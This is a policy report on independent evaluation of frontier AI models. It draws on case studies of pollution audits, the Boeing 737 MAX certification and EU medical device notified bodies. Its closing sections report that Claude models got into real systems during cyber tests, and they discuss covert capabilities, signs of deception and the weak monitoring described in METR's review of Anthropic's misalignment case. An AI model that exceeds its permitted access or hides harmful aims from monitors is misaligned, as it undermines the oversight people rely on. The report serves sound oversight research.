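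Pooling also does little if developers still choose the evaluator, since they can shop for a lenient one. The case for having a third party assign evaluators is therefore stronger. Gujarat is the best evidence for it, although the experiment there tested it together with other changes. Random assignment is harder where only two or three groups can do a test. The assigning body could then rotate among them, exclude any with a close tie to the developer, and back-check more of the work.

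Rotating evaluators is a weaker substitute. Koivula and Tlaie propose requiring evaluators to change clients after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies do. But Gujarat's original system limited audit firms to three years at the same factory, and false reports were still common. If the factory chooses the new auditor, that auditor has the same reason to please it as the old one.

### Disclosure, recusal and waiting periods

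Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers decide which results need a second test, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all knew that factories paid their auditors and agreed that the reports were unreliable, yet the false reports continued.

Disclosure also fails when the rules are vague. The FDA relies on members to report their own interests, and GAO found that the agency still hadn't finished guidance on financial conflicts more than 13 years after a law required it. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the section of the FDA's form on less direct ties, headed "Other Involvements," takes up about 2% of the form. An AI evaluator should have to disclose with each report its fees from the developer, the share of its income they represent, the value of any free credits, and any staff who own shares in the developer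 or recently worked there.

Recusing a biased expert may exclude the person who understands the decision best. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, and she warned that simply counting them would lose good experts along with bad ones. Her results support strict rules for experts who advise only the developer whose model is under test. Experts who have worked for several rival developers could take part after disclosing those ties, though the evidence for this leniency is fairly weak. Where nobody else has the necessary skill, the FDA's waivers are a reasonable model, because the agency has to publish its reasons before the meeting.

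*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on placing evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Evaluators who work there every day would see more, but they could grow close to the staff, as TÜV's auditors did at PIP, so they would need fixed terms and an employer other than the developer.

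Waiting periods between jobs have the least evidence behind them, since none of these studies measured their effect. A waiting period should make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient evaluator with a job, but a long ban would discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators. A narrower rule would discourage fewer of them. For a year or two, it could bar former employees from testing their old company's models and bar evaluators from taking a job at a developer they had just tested. Both groups could still test other companies' models during that time, as long as they had sold any shares in those companies.

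## Whether a regulator can supervise the testers it relies on

Better rules on pay, assignment and job changes can make evaluators more honest, but an agency that relies on evaluators must also be able to tell when their work is wrong. American aircraft certification shows how an agency can lose that ability. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had left most of the safety checks on the design to Boeing's own employees.

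### How Boeing's engineers came to act for the FAA

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, its manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate some of these findings to qualified people outside the government. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years because its own staff is small and the manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft best.

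The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives that authority to a company instead. Boeing chooses, pays and supervises the engineers who act for the FAA. Its managers also stood between these engineers and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

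The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep work that was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, so the 737 MAX was not unusual.

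Which tasks a regulator keeps matters more than how many. If the FAA had picked its remaining 12 tasks at random, it would have had only a 13% chance of keeping any particular one. To choose well, it had to know which parts of the design were dangerous.

### The flight-control software

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

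Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. That figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing expected pilots to overcome without trouble. But in 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing later let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which takes about nine seconds. A pilot who reacted that slowly would face the full movement, and MCAS could then activate again.

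The House committee's account shows how little of this reached the people at the FAA who needed it:

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Boeing never shares the result, because no rule specifically requires it |
| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact"; an engineer who acts for the FAA agrees | MCAS gets little attention |
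| March 2016 | Executives approve a stronger MCAS that also works at lower speeds; the same day, Boeing's chief technical pilot asks to remove it from the pilots' manual | An official agrees without knowing about the change; FAA test pilots learn of it but don't tell other offices |
| June 2016 | An engineer who acts for the FAA questions whether MCAS can activate repeatedly; Boeing makes minor adjustments | Boeing does not pass on the concern |
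| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits safety analyses covering MCAS | The FAA hands the final approval of two analyses back to Boeing |

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018. MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed the following March.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS, and told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the software to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that the FAA received some of this information. It could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign when he asked to change the manual. But the FAA needed to know more than that MCAS existed to judge whether it was safe. The agency received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, while important assumptions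 stayed in internal documents.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) supported the report's main finding about the FAA. In 2021 it also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The OIG added that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so better compliance with it would not have solved the problem.

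### What the FAA could no longer judge

The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, compared with about 1,500 in Boeing's ODA unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA engineers had to check the work the agency had kept and also supervise the work it had delegated to Boeing.

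Delegation may itself have weakened the engineers' skills. The review team concluded that the engineers had not been involved enough and so may have lacked the technical insight to judge whether the aircraft met the rules. An agency that stops doing a kind of test gradually loses the people who can tell when others do it badly.

Evaluating the four-second assumption about pilots' reactions needed a different kind of expertise, and the FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. The review team found no studies supporting it, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to respond to unusual events. Boeing was therefore relying on a weak standard that the FAA itself had published.

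The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had understood MCAS, they would probably have examined it separately and noticed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. This is easier to see after two crashes, but the FAA did have a way to look more closely. It had prepared 88 special papers on other questions about the aircraft and none on MCAS.

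More engineers would have helped only if their managers listened to them. The House committee describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on rudder cable protection for the 737 MAX and lightning protection for the 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. But only a quarter of those surveyed across the wider safety organisation replied, and dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to reply.

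Boeing's engineers were under pressure too. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the respondents who acted for the FAA reported potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Company procedures required them to try to settle technical problems inside Boeing first. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure these engineers were adequately independent.

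The FAA had received warnings about its supervision before it approved the aircraft. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's checks on companies with delegated authority often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious dangers. In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

### The defence of delegation

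Flying became much safer while the FAA delegated most of its certification work. In 2018 the agency said that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. Better aircraft, new rules and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team also helped, but the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always dangerous.

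The international review team took a similar view. Most aviation authorities delegate some work, and the team thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. It recommended that the FAA be more directly involved in safety-critical areas but did not recommend abolishing the ODA.

Doing everything in-house would also be expensive. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told senators in March 2019 that ending delegation altogether would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA had an interest in defending its system, and keeping a few more critical tasks on each aircraft in-house would cost far less.

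Accidents are a slow way to find out whether delegation is working, because years can pass between a bad approval and a crash. An earlier warning came in 2013, when battery fires led authorities to ground the Boeing 787 worldwide. The 787 had also been certified with delegated checks. The NTSB found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit and that the FAA had missed the flaw.

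### Authority withdrawn and returned

Congress changed the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it, bars companies from interfering with them, and protects their right to contact the agency directly. Manufacturers must also disclose how safety-critical systems work and fail, including software that moves the controls without a pilot's command.

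The law allows larger fines for undue pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Larger fines were overdue, since Boeing had agreed to pay only $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure, compared with a gross profit of nearly $20 billion in 2018. In December 2021, after the law passed, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the FAA was investigating continued pressure on Boeing's delegated staff.

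An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. Direct access to the FAA is less useful to an engineer whose manager can retaliate in these ways.

A month before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA then limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

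This was a fault in one aircraft, not in the approved design. Every new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The FAA's decision to issue the certificates itself did not prevent the accident. A government inspector who arrives after workers have closed up the cabin wall can easily overlook a missing bolt.

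In September 2025 the FAA began to return this authority, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks (AviationPros, *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*). After an eight-month review found that the two produced comparable results, the FAA restored Boeing's full authority from July 20, 2026 (AVweb, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

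Alternating the work was a sensible way to return it to Boeing, because the FAA could compare Boeing's results with its own on similar aircraft. But the comparison couldn't reveal faults that both groups missed, and Boeing's staff knew when it was their turn. The FAA argued that sharing the job of issuing certificates would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. That is plausible, since inspectors would have the best chance of noticing missing bolts during assembly.

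Boeing also retains a broad role in engineering approvals. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reported that the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority (ODA) for three years from June 2025, after finding improvement in most areas. Yet the Department of Transportation's inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One concerns new technology in existing aircraft models, and the other concerns the FAA group that agreed to remove MCAS from the manual.

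### Four abilities a regulator has to keep

A regulator can delegate most of its testing and still supervise it, but the MCAS case suggests that it needs at least four things.

- It needs staff who can repeat a test. They need not repeat every test, but they should do enough to keep their skills and should choose the most dangerous parts themselves. A small FAA team with a simulator and some unsuspecting airline pilots could have shown that four seconds was too short.
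- It needs a right to raw data, including failed tests, assumptions and later design changes. Testers and manufacturers should have to send unfavourable results without being asked, because a regulator can't request a document it doesn't know exists.
- It needs the power to take back a task without first proving misconduct. Spare staff and permission to delay an approval make that power usable. The FAA could keep work for itself, but before the 737 MAX's approval it was handing more work to Boeing. In an older case, it took more than three years to remove one outside engineer whose work had worried it.
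- It needs a direct channel through which testers can report pressure. The channel should bypass their managers, and the regulator should protect their pay and jobs if they use it.

Each ability depends on the others. A regulator can do little with raw data unless it has people who can interpret it, and frightened testers may not tell it which data to ask for. Having all four abilities would still not have solved every problem at the FAA, because its test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS but did not tell the colleagues responsible for pilot training.

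### Which of these the AI bodies have

None of the three AI bodies has delegated approvals as the FAA has, but all rely on tests that contractors write and on information from developers.

| Ability | CAISSI (US) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can repeat a test | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, with a large technical staff | Some, but few people |
| Right to raw data | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models |
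| Power to take back a task | Over its own contractors' work, but not developers' tests | Over its own contractors' work, but not developers' tests | Over its contractors' work; it can also test a model itself after a developer's evaluator has done so |
| Direct channel for testers | No dedicated channel announced | No dedicated channel announced | A confidential reporting tool, with legal protection for people who use it |

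CAISSI showed in its DeepSeek evaluation that it can rerun a developer's test. It would struggle to do this regularly for every leading developer on its current budget and without a permanent head. It also has no legal right to see a developer's failed tests. The companies that signed the September accord promised to hire auditors, but the published terms don't require those auditors to send anything to CAISSI, and they don't give CAISSI the power to replace a bad auditor.

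UK AISI is better placed to check a contractor's work, because its own staff already plan and run most of its evaluations. But its access is weak, because a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to provide the next model or the records behind its own tests. UK AISI and CAISI could both ask developers to promise in their agreements to hand over unfavourable results and report later changes to a model. Such promises would not give them a legal right to this information, but a developer that refused would at least reveal a gap in their access.

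A reporting channel would be the easiest thing for regulators to add. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some of the developers' own safety staff when they report catastrophic dangers to state or federal officials. An outside evaluator who loses access after a harsh report needs protection too. The EU has had a reporting tool since November 2025. Its general whistleblower law, which also covers contractors, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

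The AI Office has the most complete set of powers, and its independent scientific panel can alert it to a danger. Its main weakness is its small staff. The FAA had 45 people to oversee Boeing alone, and the international review team doubted that this was enough. The AI Office's unit of 36 has to oversee every developer covered by the rules.

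## Whether there are enough qualified evaluators

An agency with too few staff can hire outside testers, but only if enough good ones exist. The EU ran into a shortage with medical devices. In 2017 it gave more duties to its notified bodies, the private organisations that check devices before sale, and made all of them qualify again before they could take on those duties.

### Europe's notified bodies

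The number of notified bodies had already fallen from 87 in 2012 to 59 in 2018 as authorities supervised them more strictly after the PIP implant scandal, according to MedTech Europe's *Notified Bodies (NBs)* (2018). Requalifying was expected to take each body 18 months on average, including about eight months of formalities after the inspectors' visit. By July 2018, more than a year after the new regulation came into force, none of the 59 had qualified. Hiring was also slow to help, because new assessors needed one to two years to become fully operational.

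MedTech Europe represents manufacturers, who wanted more time, but it was right about the shortage. Only 18 bodies had qualified in 2020 and 42 in 2023, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The total reached 53 in early 2026, still below the 55 that Citeline's *Hungary’s New Designation Pushes EU Medical Device Notified Body Count To 50* gives for May 2017.

The EU responded by postponing its deadlines. The main rules were due to apply in May 2020, but lawmakers delayed them by a year during the pandemic. Devices with old certificates then had until May 2024 to get new ones. Lawmakers later extended that to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided that manufacturers met certain conditions. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the extensions to bottlenecks at the notified bodies. According to RAPS's *EU Commission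 proposes major reforms to MDR*, the European Commission said the extensions were meant to prevent product shortages and let the notified bodies and manufacturers catch up.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) tracks the work since then:

| Date | Notified bodies | Device applications so far | Device certificates so far |
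|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference of 15,000 between the last two columns doesn't show how many devices are waiting, because the applications include requests to change existing certificates and some that were refused or withdrawn, and one application can lead to several certificates. But the waits are long. In February 2026, most bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system after signing a contract. When they also had to review the product itself, 41% of them took more than 18 months.

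Manufacturers cause some of this delay. Only 14 of 52 bodies said more than half the files they received were complete. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's previous survey, 48 of 52 bodies had clients who asked to postpone sending their technical documents. By then the shortage of assessors had eased a good deal. The bodies had about 4,900 full-time-equivalent staff and contractors doing assessments, and 48 of the 52 were accepting new clients.

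The number of bodies is a poor guide to capacity, because most of them are small. Of the 41 that Team-NB surveyed, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. Losing one of the largest would reduce capacity far more than losing several of the others.

The Commission now also wants to reduce the work. Its proposal of December 16, 2025 would end the general five-year limit on certificates, although notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews. It would also move some products, such as reusable surgical instruments, into lower risk classes. The UK government expects the EU to adopt the changes in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has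 just adopted its position.

Europe could tolerate postponing its deadlines because the devices already had certificates under the old rules. A new AI model has no earlier certificate, so if no evaluator is available, a regulator has to delay the launch or allow it without the test. The EU's Code of Practice for AI already allows a launch without the test when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one.

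### Cryptographic modules

A *cryptographic module* is hardware or software that encrypts data. American federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information need modules that have passed a scheme run by NIST and Canada's cyber security centre. The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory to test the module and write a report. Government reviewers check the report, send back questions and issue the certificate. The laboratories can hire more people as business grows, but all their reports go to the same small group of reviewers.

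That group fell behind after NIST began moving to a new standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2020. Vendors hurried to submit modules under the old standard before it closed to new applications in 2022, while the reviewers had to learn the new one. Finished reports had typically waited a few months for review, but by 2023 waits of more than a year were common.

NIST has tried several ways to reduce the queue. It had already automated its tests of encryption algorithms in 2020, but this saved time mainly for the laboratories, so it did not prevent the queue. It later started a project to automate more of the module tests and the reports. It has also issued interim certificates, which require a shorter government review and last two years instead of the usual five. They are a sensible compromise, since they rely more on the laboratory but limit how long a mistake can last.

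An AI scheme would have the same weak point if private evaluators did the testing and a government centre had to approve every result. Adding evaluators would then lengthen the queue at the centre. The centre could avoid this by approving the evaluators instead and checking a sample of their reports afterwards, as the US audit oversight board does with accounting firms.

### Private reviewers of low-risk medical devices

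The United States has had a different problem with private reviewers of medical devices, which is that manufacturers have sent them only a small share of eligible applications. In 1997 Congress let manufacturers of many low- and moderate-risk devices take their applications to an accredited private reviewer instead of the FDA. The reviewer makes a recommendation, and the FDA has 30 days to decide.

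Medical device manufacturers had little reason to pay for private review. The FDA charged nothing for its own reviews until Congress introduced fees in 2002. The law also excluded permanent implants, life-supporting devices and many devices that needed clinical data from private review, so the reviewers could not gain experience with harder cases. And FDA staff often repeated much of the private reviewer's work, which used up the time manufacturers had hoped to save. In 2017 the FDA agreed to cut back on routine repeat reviews.

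A government that wants private AI evaluators to expand therefore has to give them steady work. A developer that can get a free test from CAISSI has little reason to buy a similar one, particularly if CAISSI would repeat the private test anyway. Some repetition is necessary to catch lenient evaluators, but checking a random fifth of the results, as in Gujarat, costs much less than checking them all.

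### The supply of AI evaluators

ABC News reports that CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The figures may cover different years or different parts of the budget, but both show a very large gap. The gap seems to affect results too. According to Transformer, recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

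Neither agency has a large staff. UK AISI claimed on its homepage in August 2026 to have more than 100 technical staff, according to the website veda.ng. If the three-to-one ratio between the two agencies also holds for technical staff, CAISI has roughly 30. The enforcement unit of the EU's AI Office has 36 people, and they do much more than testing.

Nobody seems to publish a count of outside evaluators of frontier models. The groups that come up most often include METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, FAR.AI and Transluce, all small specialist organisations. At a congressional briefing in December 2025, Miles Brundage of the AI auditing institute AVERI compared the field with the US audit oversight board. The board employs about 800 people, probably more than the whole AI assurance field, according to Fathom's account.

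That comparison can't include everyone who sells AI assurance. The British government counted 524 companies in that market in the UK alone, and they surely employ more than 800 people. The comparison is plausible if it covers only the much smaller group who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Even then, it understates the difference between the two fields, because the board's 800 employees only supervise auditors, and the accounting firms employ many thousands more people.

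More money would help, though not immediately. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged American centre with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. The low end is more than three times what Obernolte's bill would authorise. Much of the set-up cost would presumably go on secure computing facilities, which take time to build.

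### Pay, computing power and clearances

Anthropic told the US government that talent is concentrated in private AI laboratories, which reduces the capacity for independent evaluation (NTIA, *Ecosystem Requirements*, 2024). Public budgets limit how many specialists an agency can hire. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. At $500,000, still well below what a leading researcher can earn at a developer, it would pay for 20.

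Computing power is similarly concentrated in the largest companies and some elite universities. Governments could offer small groups computing time in place of developers' free credits, which would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test.

Fewer people are eligible to run classified tests. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. A clearance can also take many months, so an agency that brings in a biologist when a worrying model arrives can't expect her to see classified material within the 30 days the June executive order allows.

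Rules on conflicts of interest shrink the supply further. NTIA warned that demand for qualified, strictly independent evaluators could exceed supply, at least for a while, and raise prices. Looser rules would allow more evaluators but perhaps lead to worse audits. Narrow waiting periods, which bar people only from testing companies they recently worked for, would keep more evaluators in the field.

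Demand is also growing. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to Britain's, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but only the largest developers will have to buy them. That narrow scope and the 18 months' notice make a shortage like Europe's less likely in Illinois.

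### A capacity calculation

A rough calculation shows how many evaluators one government might need to test new models. The number is

N = (R × A × W) / T

where R is the number of major releases a year, A is the number of risk areas tested for each release, W is the person-weeks that one evaluation takes, and T is the number of weeks a year that each evaluator can spend on these tests.

Suppose that five developers each release four major models or upgrades a year, which gives 20 releases. The government tests each one for cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and manipulation. Each evaluation occupies six people for four weeks, or 24 person-weeks. An evaluator works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them on release tests, because building new tests, maintaining software and writing guidance take up the rest. Then

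N = (20 × 4 × 24) / 22 ≈ 87

which is almost three times the 30 or so technical staff that CAISSI may have. UK AISI could just about manage it if nearly all its technical staff did this work. All four inputs are assumptions, so the table changes one at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases a year | 20 | 10 to 40 | 44 to 175 |
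| Risk areas per release | 4 | 2 to 6 | 44 to 131 |
| Person-weeks per evaluation | 24 | 4 to 72 | 15 to 262 |
| Weeks a year per evaluator | 22 | 11 to 33 | 175 to 58 |

Doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the answer, but person-weeks matter most because their plausible range is by far the widest. The low figure is for two people running automated tests for two weeks. The high figure is for a dozen people working for six weeks, based on the estimate by Stein and colleagues that a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. A government therefore can't say how many evaluators it needs until it decides how thorough a test has to be.

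An agency with enough evaluators for the annual total could still be short of them in its busiest weeks. At 24 person-weeks per risk area, testing one release in four risk areas within four weeks takes 24 people. Two releases in the same month would take 48, and a biologist can't fill in for a missing security engineer. An agency with 30 evaluators would have to shorten the tests, skip a risk area or ask one developer to wait, which it can't insist on if the testing is voluntary. It could prepare for these peaks by keeping outside specialists on call, with contracts and clearances already in place.

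The calculation covers testing for new releases but leaves out open-weight models, upgrades between major releases, repeat tests of private evaluators' work and investigations of incidents. Stein and colleagues estimated a much larger staff, in the hundreds, by scaling up from other industries.

### What automation can save

UK AISI's plan to use automated tests first, and longer ones only if the results are worrying, would save a great deal of labour. Suppose that the automated round takes 4 person-weeks and a quarter of the evaluations go on to a full test of 24 more. The average is then

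W = 4 + 0.25 × 24 = 10 person-weeks

and the government needs about 36 evaluators instead of 87. An agency of CAISSI's apparent size could almost do that.

But the saving depends on how many models look worrying in the automated round. If half the evaluations need the full test, the government needs 58 people. If all of them do, it needs 102, more than if it had skipped the automated round. As models improve, more will presumably reach the level that calls for a full test, so automation may save the least staff time on the models that are most important to test. The automated tests may also miss dangers that the longer ones would catch.

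Software can run and mark thousands of tasks overnight, but experts still have to decide which dangers to test for and write tasks that resemble what a real attacker would do. Someone has to find out whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators gave it poor tools. A specialist also has to judge whether a skill that earns a high score would help anyone cause harm outside the test, because a model that answers difficult laboratory questions may still be of little use to a novice with no laboratory.

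AI may also take over more of this expert work, such as drafting new tasks or searching long records of an agent's actions for suspicious behaviour. People would still need to check a sample of its work, especially if the AI comes from the developer under test. The cryptographic scheme is a warning. Faster tests produce more results, and the agency needs enough experienced people to interpret them.

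### Whether a consortium adds testers

A consortium mostly gives an agency access to evaluators who already work elsewhere. When METR or a university joins NIST's consortium, the total number of evaluators stays the same. If METR lends two people to a NIST project, it has two fewer for its own tests.

People also move between the organisations that are short of staff. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, used to be head of policy at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Fathom. Such moves spread knowledge but don't increase the number of qualified evaluators.

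A consortium can still increase the amount of testing. If ten organisations share one good biology test instead of each writing its own, they have more time to run it. Common software and reporting templates also save time. In the capacity calculation, these savings would reduce W or raise T.

It can also bring in people who don't yet test AI. A university virologist may know well which steps in making a pathogen are hardest but have no experience with AI models. She could become a useful evaluator by working alongside experienced ones for a few months. This is probably the best argument for a broad membership like that of NIST's consortium, though NIST would have to pay for her time and has published nothing to show that it runs such training.

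The EU's paid consortia do more to create jobs, because their members can use the money to hire. But the AI Office's main tender is worth only €9.08 million. Over three years, at €150,000 per person per year, that would support about 20 people across all six lots if none of it went to computing.

A government that wants more evaluators would have to pay for training places, research posts and several years of steady contracts. It should begin well before it makes testing compulsory, since assessors at Europe's notified bodies needed one to two years to become fully operational in a much more settled field. It could then phase in the requirement, starting with cyber and biological tests of the few most capable models, and extend it as more evaluators qualify.

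## What evaluators can see and publish, and how good the tests are

Training more evaluators will help only if developers show them enough to support a conclusion. Some evaluators see only a model's answers, while others read the developer's own incident records.

### From answers to internal records

At the lowest level of access, the evaluator sends questions to the model and reads the answers, as any customer can. A single success proves that the model can do something dangerous, but this access isn't enough to prove that it lacks an ability. If the model doesn't explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to or has only been trained to refuse.

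A version without safeguards removes much of that doubt and gives an idea of what thieves could do with stolen weights. But testers can't use it to find out how well the public product resists misuse, so they need the ordinary version as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends a model with representative safeguards for tests that try to defeat them, and suggests that one with limited safety training may help evaluators measure underlying abilities.

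Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators who can read it may learn why a model failed a task, or see that it treated the task as a possible test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the reasoning of models the companies used internally. But a model may not write down everything that influences its answer, so harmless-looking reasoning is fairly weak evidence that the model is safe.

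Researchers with access to a model's internal workings, the numbers it computes between the question and the answer, can look for signs of deception that don't appear in its written reasoning. Their tools can't yet account for everything a model computes, so this access is better for finding signs of deception than for ruling it out.

The developer's records and staff can show how the company uses its models, what has gone wrong and whether anyone noticed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff found a fourth case in these in August while gathering material for METR, so preparing for an outside review helped uncover an incident before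 the reviewers had read anything.

Access to records doesn't necessarily include access to the model. An evaluator who reads only documents can check whether the developer's argument is coherent, but not whether the test results in it are right. The Frontier Model Forum adds that documents describe safeguards as designed, which may differ from how they work under stress.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

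METR worked only from a document when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on catastrophic risks that dealt with *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk as low. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims in support of the rating:

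1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some situations, and that Anthropic has missed, would do little expected harm.
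5. Safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in some situations.
6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit a catastrophe from the general kind.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had also provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

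The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but rather misleading. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the rating may still hold when the models next improve, but if the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, a more capable model needs a new assessment. By September, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

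Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. The omitted examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters because Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to limit the harm from a misaligned model. Readers know that the omitted examples reflect badly on the monitoring, but they can't judge how weak it is or whether another expert would agree.

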